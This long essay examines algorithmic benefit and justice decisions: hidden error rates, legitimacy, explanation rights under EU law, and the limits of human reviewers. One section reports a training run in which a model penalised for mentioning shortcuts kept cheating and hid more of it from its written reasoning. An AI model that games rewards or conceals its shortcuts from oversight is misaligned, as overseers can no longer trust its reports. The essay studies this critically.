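Suppose the city's model refuses 1,000 claims in a year and 200 of them were honest. The manager can truthfully say that the office gets four refusals in five right. Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people worked irregular hours, and that the model was wrong about 120 of them but only 80 of the other 800. The error rate is then 60 per cent for people with irregular hours and 10 per cent for everyone else.

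The cleaner will want the tribunal to use the 60 per cent rate. But he also has two employers and lives in a particular district, and each of those groups has its own rate. Once the tribunal has added enough facts about him, he is the only member of his group, and there is no rate to apply. The city can use the record to judge whether its policy is tolerable, but nobody can use it to work out whether this man is one of the 800 or one of the 200.

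Even the error rate is hard to measure, because wrongful refusals often go unnoticed. An investigator may later catch a dishonest claimant whom the office paid, but an honest claimant who is refused borrows from his sister or moves out, and the office hears nothing more about it.

Suppose an office refuses 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and a random 2 per cent of the 1,000 appeal. That makes 20 appeals, about 4 of them from people wrongly refused. If the tribunal decides every case correctly, it finds those 4 errors and the other 196 go undetected. The office can then report 4 known mistakes in 1,000 refusals, or 0.4 per cent, when the real error rate is 20 per cent.

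The 4 successes in 20 appeals also give 20 per cent, which is the correct figure. This method works if people appeal at random, although so small a sample is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 6 to 44 per cent. In practice, people with a strong case, or a friend who knows the law, are more likely to appeal, while someone who has just lost his flat may have no address for the tribunal to write to. The share of successful appeals may therefore be too high or too low, and the same problem affects the appeal rates of health insurers.

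The city could do better by drawing 100 refusals at random and having an investigator work through each one without seeing the score. She should find about 20 errors. This takes a lot of staff time, which the city probably bought the model to save.

No amount of investigation can show whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid, or whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A lender can get around it by lending to a few randomly chosen people whom the model would refuse and accepting the losses, but a court can hardly release defendants at random.

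The hidden errors can also get into the next model. If the city retrains its system on this year's cases and counts every refusal that nobody overturned as a fraud, the training data will label 996 people as frauds, although 196 of them were honest. The new model will learn to flag people like those 196, and it will do well when the city tests it on the same records.

A record also depends on the conditions in which it was collected. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Reliability can also change over time in one place. If a delivery company opens a depot in the cleaner's city and hires 500 people on changing shifts, last year's trial will have included very few claims like theirs.

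Using a forecast can change the conditions it depends on. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predict which patients with pneumonia will die, and found that the models rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The records supported this because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment had saved them. But a hospital that relied on the models to decide whom to send home would take away the care that had made the predictions accurate.

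People who trust records reply that the model was accurate about deaths under normal treatment, and that the hospital's mistake would be using it for a different purpose without testing it again. They are right, but someone has to notice that the purpose is different. A network that had learned that asthma lowers the risk would have passed its tests. In this case the researchers noticed because they had also trained a readable model on the same data, and it contained an explicit rule that asthma lowers the risk.

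Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor may be justified in believing a reliable program's result without being justified in acting on it, because the decision also depends on the patient's values and on how much risk is acceptable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) addressed this gap between belief and action in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still saw reason for fear.

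### A correct decision that nobody has to accept

Even if the city solved all these problems and its model made almost no mistakes, its use of the model could still be illegitimate, according to an argument the philosopher John Danaher made in his 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy*. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in public decisions. He argues that public power needs a legitimate procedure as well as good outcomes, and that a procedure is not legitimate if the people subject to it can neither take part in it nor understand it.

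Danaher draws on an older argument against rule by experts. Even if the experts know best, the rest of us can reasonably ask what entitles them to be in charge. Being usually right about other people's marriages doesn't give someone the authority to dissolve them. Danaher doubts that societies will manage to resist AI systems that can't be inspected, or that people can adapt well enough to understand them.

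In 2013, police in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk on every scale. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing, among other things, that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a formula that its owner kept secret.

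In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, reasoning that he could check the answers about himself that the risk scores were based on, and that the judge had other grounds and would have imposed the same sentence anyway. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required sentencing reports to warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies raise the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

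The court thus gave Loomis roughly what the cryptographic proof gave the cleaner who applied for a loan, a chance to find errors in his own data. Loomis could point out that the form recorded an arrest that never happened, but he could not argue that the formula gave arrests too much weight. Nor could he rely on the tool's track record, because the warning also had to state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. A reliabilist therefore has as much reason as Danaher to object to the sentence.

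Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher, argued in a 2022 article that a person in this position lacks informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after one's own interests when dealing with institutions that one can't easily avoid. People need to know the rules beforehand to plan around them, and the reasons afterwards to spot a mistake and argue about it, so in her view they have a right to an explanation. Her argument applies to the cleaner even if the refusal was correct, since he has to decide whether to appeal, change his hours or look for a cheaper flat, and the score doesn't help him choose.

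Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy sociologically, as a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. An accurate system can lack legitimacy in this sense. Social media gave huge numbers of people a way to reach an audience, but the public still asked who had put a few companies in charge of speech. Abiri argues that when people can't tell why a system acted, even its correct decisions look arbitrary to them.

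Where it is impossible to explain every output, he would instead accept stable public principles about what the system is for and what it won't do, a short letter in plain language for serious decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

The weakness of this approach is that people can believe a power is rightful when it isn't. Abiri himself cites research in China in which the outward forms of law, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made respondents see even online censorship as more legitimate. He also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish policies that change little. A courteous letter might lead the cleaner to accept a refusal that was wrong. Danaher's and Vredenburgh's arguments avoid this problem because they concern what the cleaner is owed, whether or not he feels satisfied.

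Reasons affect outcomes, so they matter even to someone who cares only about outcomes and thinks people would rather have the money than the reasons. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 100 honest people a year and a readable one wrongly refuses 150. If 2 per cent of the people wrongly refused by the opaque model appeal and win, 98 stay refused. If the readable model gives each person a reason he can contest, and 40 per cent appeal and win, only 90 stay refused, so the less accurate model does less harm. These numbers are invented, and the result reverses if fewer than about 35 per cent of the people wrongly refused by the readable model win their appeals. Still, a city comparing two models should count the errors that remain after appeals, not only the errors each model makes.

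### Readable models and what-ifs

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black boxes and use models they can read. She reasoned that a separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the black box. She also denied that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and income.

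Her main example is a set of rules for the same task as COMPAS, short enough to memorise. The rules predict that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or have more than three previous offences at any age. These rules predict about as well as COMPAS. With such rules, Loomis would have known exactly what counted against him, and he could have objected to the use of his sex.

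HealthExec, reporting on a paper by the legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen with colleagues, distinguishes interpretable AI systems from "explainable" ones. An interpretable system makes its decisions with a function that people can read. An "explainable" system adds a readable function that closely matches the outputs of a black box, which still makes the decisions. If the two match in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation given to one person in ten describes a decision the system didn't make. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that such approximations can still improve users' understanding, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify what they do. That may well be enough for a doctor who can examine the patient, but it is less useful to someone whose only evidence is the decision letter.

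Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on readable models may defeat the purpose of using AI. They may be right about X-rays or long free-text files, since nobody has a ten-line rule for interpreting X-rays. The objection is weak for the cleaner's claim, which involves a modest number of facts.

If the city keeps its black box, it can still tell him what would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such counterfactual explanations in 2018. The method needs only the ability to run the model on altered inputs, so the city's contractor wouldn't have to reveal any parameters. The computer looks for an altered file x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

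λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real file, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file x′, y′ is the score the person needed, and d measures how much the two files differ. The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching that target score. For the cleaner, the result might be: "You scored 74. With one employer instead of two, you would have scored 70, and we would have paid."

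This is clear and useful, and the cleaner can use it to challenge the city by asking what having two employers has to do with honesty. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, doubts that such explanations give people as much power as their supporters suppose. For most decisions, many changes would reverse the outcome, and whoever designs the search chooses which ones to mention. The person doesn't learn the reasons for the decision or how reliable the system is, so he can only follow the advice or ignore it. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents they could keep their child if they moved house or had treatment for their mental health. Few parents would dare to refuse, so the explanation would give the state power over their lives. It also implies that the applicant is at fault, because the cleaner learns what he should change about himself but not whether the city should change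 its rule.

Full technical disclosure is no better, in her view, because ordinary people can't use it and come to depend on experts, who often work for the company that built the system. She wants governments to justify the system as a whole in terms the public can judge. They would have to defend its purpose, what it optimises, and who gains and loses from it. The city could already do that for its cut-off of 70, but this would not explain the cleaner's own score, and neither would the records that Kroll asks for.

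### What European law now requires

Judges in Luxembourg had to decide how much explanation a person can ask for after an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, whom the court papers call CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low in an automated assessment. She asked how the firm had worked this out. It replied that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the information the firm sent her even showed very good credit standing.

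In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The firm had to tell her, concisely and intelligibly, which procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to get this result. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and its main purpose is to let people contest them. An expert in Vienna had wanted the firm to hand over its mathematical formula, but the court held that neither a formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the firm could meet this duty by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

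A firm can no longer withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. According to MLex's summary of the judgment, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a firm that believes the information includes a trade secret must turn to an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides, a procedure Loomis did not have.

The ruling requires an account of how the decision was actually made. A general description of credit scoring doesn't meet that standard, and neither does a plausible story about CK. But she can't tell a true account from one that is merely plausible. She found out that something was wrong only because the firm's account contradicted the refusal. If the firm had sent her a false account consistent with the refusal, she might have believed it.

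### When the model writes the explanation

The city's office may soon use a language model to read the whole file and draft the refusal letter, including the reasons. Such models can also write out their reasoning in plain English before they answer. This appears to solve the whole problem, because the text reads like an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

Whether the account is true depends partly on how the developer trained the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model takes a shortcut when it earns the reward without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. In a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google reports that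 words about cheating became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

If the signs of cheating are a fair guide to how much there was, the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it left out of its written reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have seen cheating fall from 89 shortcuts to about 80. The result comes from one small run, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still worth reading.

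A benefits office could easily put the same kind of pressure on its model's explanations. If it kept retraining the model to write letters that tribunals uphold, it would be rewarding reasons that sound acceptable, whether or not they had produced the refusal. Zerilli and colleagues would point out that human officials also learn to give acceptable reasons. But the office can rerun its model with one fact changed as often as it likes, and nobody can do that with an official. If the letter gives the cleaner's irregular payslips as the reason, a tribunal can order the office to replace them with steady ones in the file and run the model again, ideally many times, since such models may answer differently on each run. If the result is still a refusal, the letter either gave the wrong reason or left out another one that was enough by itself, and he needs to know which before the hearing.

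## When a human reviewer really checks

A tribunal can rerun the city's model with different payslips only after the cleaner has lost his rent support and appealed. Under step 3 of the argument from checking, a competent person is supposed to recognise the bad decision and stop it before the letter goes out. In his case that person is the caseworker, or the second official if the office has one.

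She can do this only if her job gives her five things:

- information about the claim that doesn't come from the model, such as the payslips and the tenancy agreement
- enough knowledge of the rules to see that the refusal breaks them
- time to open the file and read it
- authority to cancel the refusal
- no penalty for cancelling it

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring software, treats a human in the loop as weak evidence of oversight unless that person has time, authority and information. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* adds expertise and institutional support to these requirements.

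Offices easily overlook the penalty for disagreeing with an algorithm, because it is often just extra work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of child neglect, and staff who override it have to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. There are good reasons for that rule, but it makes disagreeing take longer than agreeing. Managers add to the penalty when they tie staff targets to an algorithm's output.

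### Two minutes a case

Suppose the city replaces its model with a much better one that gets 98 per cent of claims right. It gives the caseworker 240 of the model's decisions to approve in an eight-hour day, which leaves her two minutes for each. About five are wrong, and she doesn't know which.

If the reviewer needs 20 minutes to compare the payslips, the tenancy agreement and the rules properly, she can check 24 files a day. If she picks them at random, she will find a wrong decision about every other day. The city would need ten caseworkers to check every file, as many as it would need to decide the claims without the model.

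She could instead spend about two minutes on each of the 240 decisions. Say she catches three of the five errors, which would be impressive at that speed, and mistakenly overturns 3 per cent of the 235 correct decisions, or about seven. There would then be nine mistakes, compared with five from the model alone. The city may still prefer the nine if the three people she helped would have lost their flats and the seven new mistakes are payments to people who weren't entitled to them. But anyone who judged her by accuracy alone would conclude that she should stop reviewing.

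A more sensible arrangement is for the reviewer to read only the refusals. If there are 60, she has eight minutes for each, and the office accepts that it will miss some wrongful payments.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and more costly to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable. For example, if a careful reading takes the caseworker eight extra minutes and one decision in 50 is wrong, she finds an error for every 400 minutes of effort. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, she needs 8,000 minutes, or more than 16 working days. A bonus for each error found would have to be twenty times as large to make the effort equally worthwhile.

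### What happens when the machine is wrong

We can calculate how little time the reviewer has, but not how well people use that time. Researchers have studied this since the first automated cockpits. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.

The experiment closest to the cleaner's case is in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). It tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles from non-profit organisations that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

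Caseworkers without the chatbot's suggestions got 49 per cent of the questions right, and those with suggestions from a nearly perfect chatbot got 76 per cent. Even a poor chatbot, right between 53 and 73 per cent of the time, raised the average to 57 per cent. But caseworkers were bad at noticing when the chatbot was wrong. On questions where the researchers had planted wrong suggestions, seeing one cut accuracy by 18 percentage points, to about half the control group's. On easy questions, which at least three in four unaided caseworkers answered correctly, it cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

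Participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match). They reported following its advice about 70 per cent of the time, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. They also rejected good advice, and on hard questions a group whose chatbot was always right scored only 65 per cent.

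Officials might do better. These caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up, so they lacked the independent information at the top of the list. More than a third also failed a check on whether they were reading carefully. The researchers kept them in the main results, arguing that distracted staff are closer to real working conditions, which I think was right.

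Specialists doing their own job can fail in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice. Still, the radiologists could see the images and could have ignored the suggestions.

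Training doesn't eliminate the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a small randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. After adjustment, those doctors' diagnostic scores were 14 points lower than the others'. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points.

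Reviewers are no better at catching unfairness, according to an experiment at the European Commission's research centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some used an AI that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. Both groups followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and said they needed guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it. For a job applicant, the employer's choice of software mattered more than whether a person reviewed its advice.

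An earlier set of experiments seems to contradict this. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed people in the Netherlands a prediction that a teacher would perform badly or well, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They said that the prediction came from an algorithm in some cases and from a human expert in others. People followed the two about equally, which meant there was no sign of automation bias, and a later version with 1,345 civil servants gave the same result. In one study, however, members of the public were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants didn't show that pattern, perhaps because a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had made them wary.

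Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer to a machine more than to an expert, while the later trials tested whether bad advice makes people's decisions worse, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. For example, a caseworker who trusts the model as much as she trusts a colleague may still approve a wrongful refusal.

### How reliance builds up

In the mammogram study, the first ten suggestions were all correct, because the researchers wanted the radiologists to trust the system before it made mistakes. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time builds the same trust in a caseworker over several months, without anyone intending it.

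*The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers, or both. In a later summary of his findings for policymakers, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people came to rely more on formats that gave direct answers, and once they did, they were less able to spot even obvious errors by the chatbot. He adds that time pressure, productivity targets and managers' approval can make reliance the rational choice for an employee.

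A score of 74 gives the caseworker a direct answer. The model could instead show her something closer to an instruction, such as "compare the March payslip with the income declared in April". She would then have to open the file to do anything. This would take minutes that the office bought the model to save, so an efficiency review would probably favour the score.

Time pressure alone doesn't make people rely on their own judgement. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 485 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant, half of them with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy overall, and people still relied heavily on the assistant.

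### When reviewers do catch errors

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on questions such as whether a criminal will reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies may come from participants who had no incentive to check. The radiologists show that expertise alone isn't enough, but the survey is a good reason not to judge officials by how paid online workers behave.

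Staff in Allegheny County are the best-known example of successful review. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that they overrode many of the erroneous scores produced by the county's software, despite the paperwork. A likely reason is that staff who screen reports of neglect know what the caller reported as well as the score, so they can notice when a low score doesn't fit a frightening report. The guard who checked the video and saw an unarmed man had the same advantage, as does the driver of a self-driving car, who can see the road.

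The mammogram readers had the image, but to check a suggestion they had to do the whole difficult job again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify independently. The caseworker should therefore be fairly good at catching a misread payslip, and much worse at checking a prediction that the claimant is dishonest.

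Reviewers also do better when they are told where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in general tests and a coloured traffic light for each case, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The traffic light combined ratings from three other AI models, so these doctors were still partly relying on AI to judge when to distrust ChatGPT. Fortune (2024) describes a simpler method, in which highlighting possible errors in an AI's text helped people find more of them but slowed them down.

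It also matters whether reviewers expect to answer for the check. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which such accountability reduced automation bias. iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* reports six experiments with over 1,300 people, in which researchers identified a lack of accountability for monitoring as the main reason employees stop validating AI output. This gives the office a reason to hold the caseworker responsible for reading the file, but it would be unfair to do so without giving her the time to read it.

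*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the American military academy at West Point changed their answers after seeing advice less often than the general public did, possibly because they were better trained. But a reviewer who never changes her mind also ignores advice when it's right, as the Los Angeles caseworkers often did.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Policymakers mostly wrote their rules without consulting this evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining "meaningful".

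Green argues that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, and that the policies do harm. When a city proposes to use an unreliable model, people object. The city promises that an official will have the last word, and the objection loses its force. The official then fails to catch most of the errors, but the model is already in use. As an example of this rhetoric, Green cites the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision but described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics complained.

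He is especially critical of relying on overrides. If an agency trusts a tool only on condition that staff often overrule it, he thinks the agency should improve the tool or drop it. He finds the same confusion in the Loomis case, where the Wisconsin court let judges consider a risk score but upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Scores serve no purpose if they never change a sentence, and the court's reassurance is empty if they sometimes do.

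One could defend the court by arguing that a score may properly count as one piece of evidence, as a probation officer's opinion does, and tip only the close cases. This defense is coherent, but it assumes that judges can control how much weight they give the score. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to put more weight on risk than on other considerations.

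Some of the studies he relied on used laypeople, but trials with professionals haven't, on the whole, supported the policies either. Allegheny County and the traffic-light trial are better replies to his argument, since both show that review can work under particular conditions. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* concludes that authorities should test oversight before relying on it. It also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

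Green would agree about testing. He proposes "institutional oversight," in which an agency must justify its use of an algorithm in writing and show evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public must approve the justification before the agency starts using the algorithm. So the dispute is mainly about whether an agency may use an algorithm before it has shown that review works. Green would not allow this, but most of the policies he studied do, on the grounds that there is a human reviewer.

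Even an excellent reviewer can't change the cut-off. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) uses the term "oversight fallacy" for placing accountability at the end of the chain when designers and managers have already chosen the objectives and the data.

### When the law says that a person decided

Whether a human reviewer really checks a decision matters legally, because several laws give people extra rights when no human took the decision. The EU's GDPR, for example, generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. An organization could try to avoid that rule by having an employee sign off on each decision without checking it.

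The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been worked out, SCHUFA replied in general terms, withheld the rest as a trade secret, and said the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no one to get an explanation from, because SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated. *Better together*, an article on oversight in European law, cites the ruling among those in which the court linked the fairness of automated decisions to human intervention.

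This could help the cleaner. If the caseworker signs every refusal above 70, a court could find that the model decided his claim, whatever the letter says. The answer would be less clear if she overturned one refusal in 30.

Britain has taken a different course with Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which has applied since 5 February 2026 (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). People subject to a significant, solely automated decision have the right to receive information about it, make representations, have a human intervene, and contest it. These safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced the result.

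This creates an awkward incentive. If a British council can persuade a court that the caseworker's two-minute glance was meaningful, the cleaner loses the article's protection. He may then be worse off in this respect than a claimant whose file nobody looked at, who can demand a human review.

Huq looks for a remedy in an older rule of English public law. In the 1970s the council in Tameside, near Manchester, abandoned an approved plan to replace its grammar schools. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary thought the council couldn't select pupils in time and ordered it to carry out the plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister hadn't found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection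 without the teachers.

Huq argues that an official who relies on AI has a similar duty to inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. An authority that relied heavily on a model without asking how it performs on irregular incomes would then be open to challenge. But judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. It isn't enough that further inquiry would have been sensible. Paul Craig, an expert on administrative law, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq thinks it can adapt, because information about a model becomes more central to a rational decision the more the official depends on it.

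The duty also concerns what the authority found out, not how attentively the caseworker read. A council with a thorough trial report might satisfy it even if the caseworker approved the refusal in ten seconds.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, including those that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. The Act also requires those who use the system to choose reviewers with competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those used to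 assess benefits.

These provisions cover most of the five things the caseworker needs, but they don't set how many minutes she should have for each file. The trial in Pakistan suggests that knowing about automation bias does little to protect against it.

### Measuring the review

A court or auditor can collect several kinds of evidence on whether the caseworker really reviews refusals, but the caseworker or her manager can distort each kind.

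The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it can't distinguish careful review from careless review. Green notes that European and British data protection guidance treats a decision as effectively automated if the human almost always agrees with the algorithm. But a perfect reviewer of a model that is right 98 per cent of the time would agree with it 98 per cent of the time, and so might someone who overturns the occasional case without checking any. If a model makes five errors in 240 decisions, a caseworker who cancels exactly those five has the same override rate as one who cancels five at random and on average catches a tenth of an error. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses agreement with the AI as its measure of automation bias, so the same caution applies there.

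A manager can easily produce a respectable override rate by telling staff to overturn a few decisions a week. The direction of the overrides matters too. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail.

A very short review time can rule out a real check. If the log shows that the caseworker approved a refusal four seconds after opening it, she didn't read the payslips. A longer time proves much less, since she can leave the file open while she does something else. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers who saw suggestions still followed the wrong ones, even though they took a median of 37 seconds per question, compared with 38 for caseworkers without suggestions.

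Written reasons give a tribunal something to test. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American courts have long used records and reasons as substitutes for examining the substance of decisions, and often ask whether a decision is plausible rather than whether it is correct. A caseworker with 240 files will soon have a standard sentence that sounds plausible, or get a language model to write one. The office can make stock reasons harder to use by requiring her to mention a fact from the file that doesn't appear in the output she is reviewing. But if the office asks for reasons only when she disagrees with that output, she has another motive to agree.

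The medical trials used planted errors because they directly test whether a reviewer catches wrong decisions. An auditor could slip 20 wrongful refusals into a month's work, making sure that none reaches a real claimant, and count how many the caseworker cancels. If she cancels 15, the office can estimate that she catches 75 per cent of wrongful refusals, although with so small a test the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. The test loses its value if she learns to recognise the planted files, or if the manager chooses only obvious mistakes, such as a missing payslip, and leaves out harder cases, such as claimants with two employers and changing hours. The caseworker should also have her normal workload during the test, because with only a few files she could check each one more carefully than usual.

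*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing reviewers who see the AI's prediction with people who decide alone, and measuring how serious the errors are and whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups. In the benefits office, a second official could decide a random 100 claims without seeing the scores. If the officials who see the scores refuse 30 of those claims and the second official refuses 18, the scores are probably changing decisions, and an investigator can read the disputed files to find out who was right. Deciding the 100 claims again takes about 33 hours of staff time at 20 minutes a file. The comparison is the hardest of these tests to fake, provided that an auditor draws the sample and the second official can't see the scores.

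## Where trust goes when people rely on an algorithm

When an auditor draws the 100 claims and a second official decides them again, the city has to rely on the auditor's honesty and the official's care. This is a problem for step 5 of the argument from checking, which holds that checking makes trust unnecessary. The example for step 5 was a shopper who weighs her potatoes at home and so doesn't have to rely on the grocer's honesty. She still relies on her kitchen scales, but the grocer didn't make them, and she can test them with a litre of water, which should weigh a kilogram. Step 5 is false if taken literally, but she is clearly better off for weighing the potatoes.

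Bitcoin users have taken step 5 about as far as possible. One or more unknown people, using the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, designed this digital currency in 2008 so that strangers could pay each other online without a bank. Many of its users follow the motto "Don't trust, verify".

### Authority without anyone vouching for it

In a 2009 blog post, the writer Clay Shirky used the term "algorithmic authority" for the decision to treat the output of an unmanaged process as authoritative. The process draws on many sources, some of them untrustworthy, and nobody tells readers "Trust this because you trust me". His example was PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, whose rankings most people accept.

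Lustig and Nardi's *Algorithmic Authority* (2015) uses the term more broadly, to mean the legitimate power of algorithms to direct what people do and to influence what they take to be true. The cleaner's score of 74 has both effects, because the caseworker treats it as a fact about him and it determines which letter she sends.

The term "legitimate" comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined authority as power that people accept as rightful without coercion. Lustig (2022), a longer version of the study, places algorithms mainly in Weber's "rational-legal" category, where people accept power because it looks like an efficient and impartial means to an end. An algorithm therefore needs to appear objective and fully automatic to keep its authority. By Weber's definition, the score has authority over the caseworker, who accepts it, but only power over the cleaner, who doesn't.

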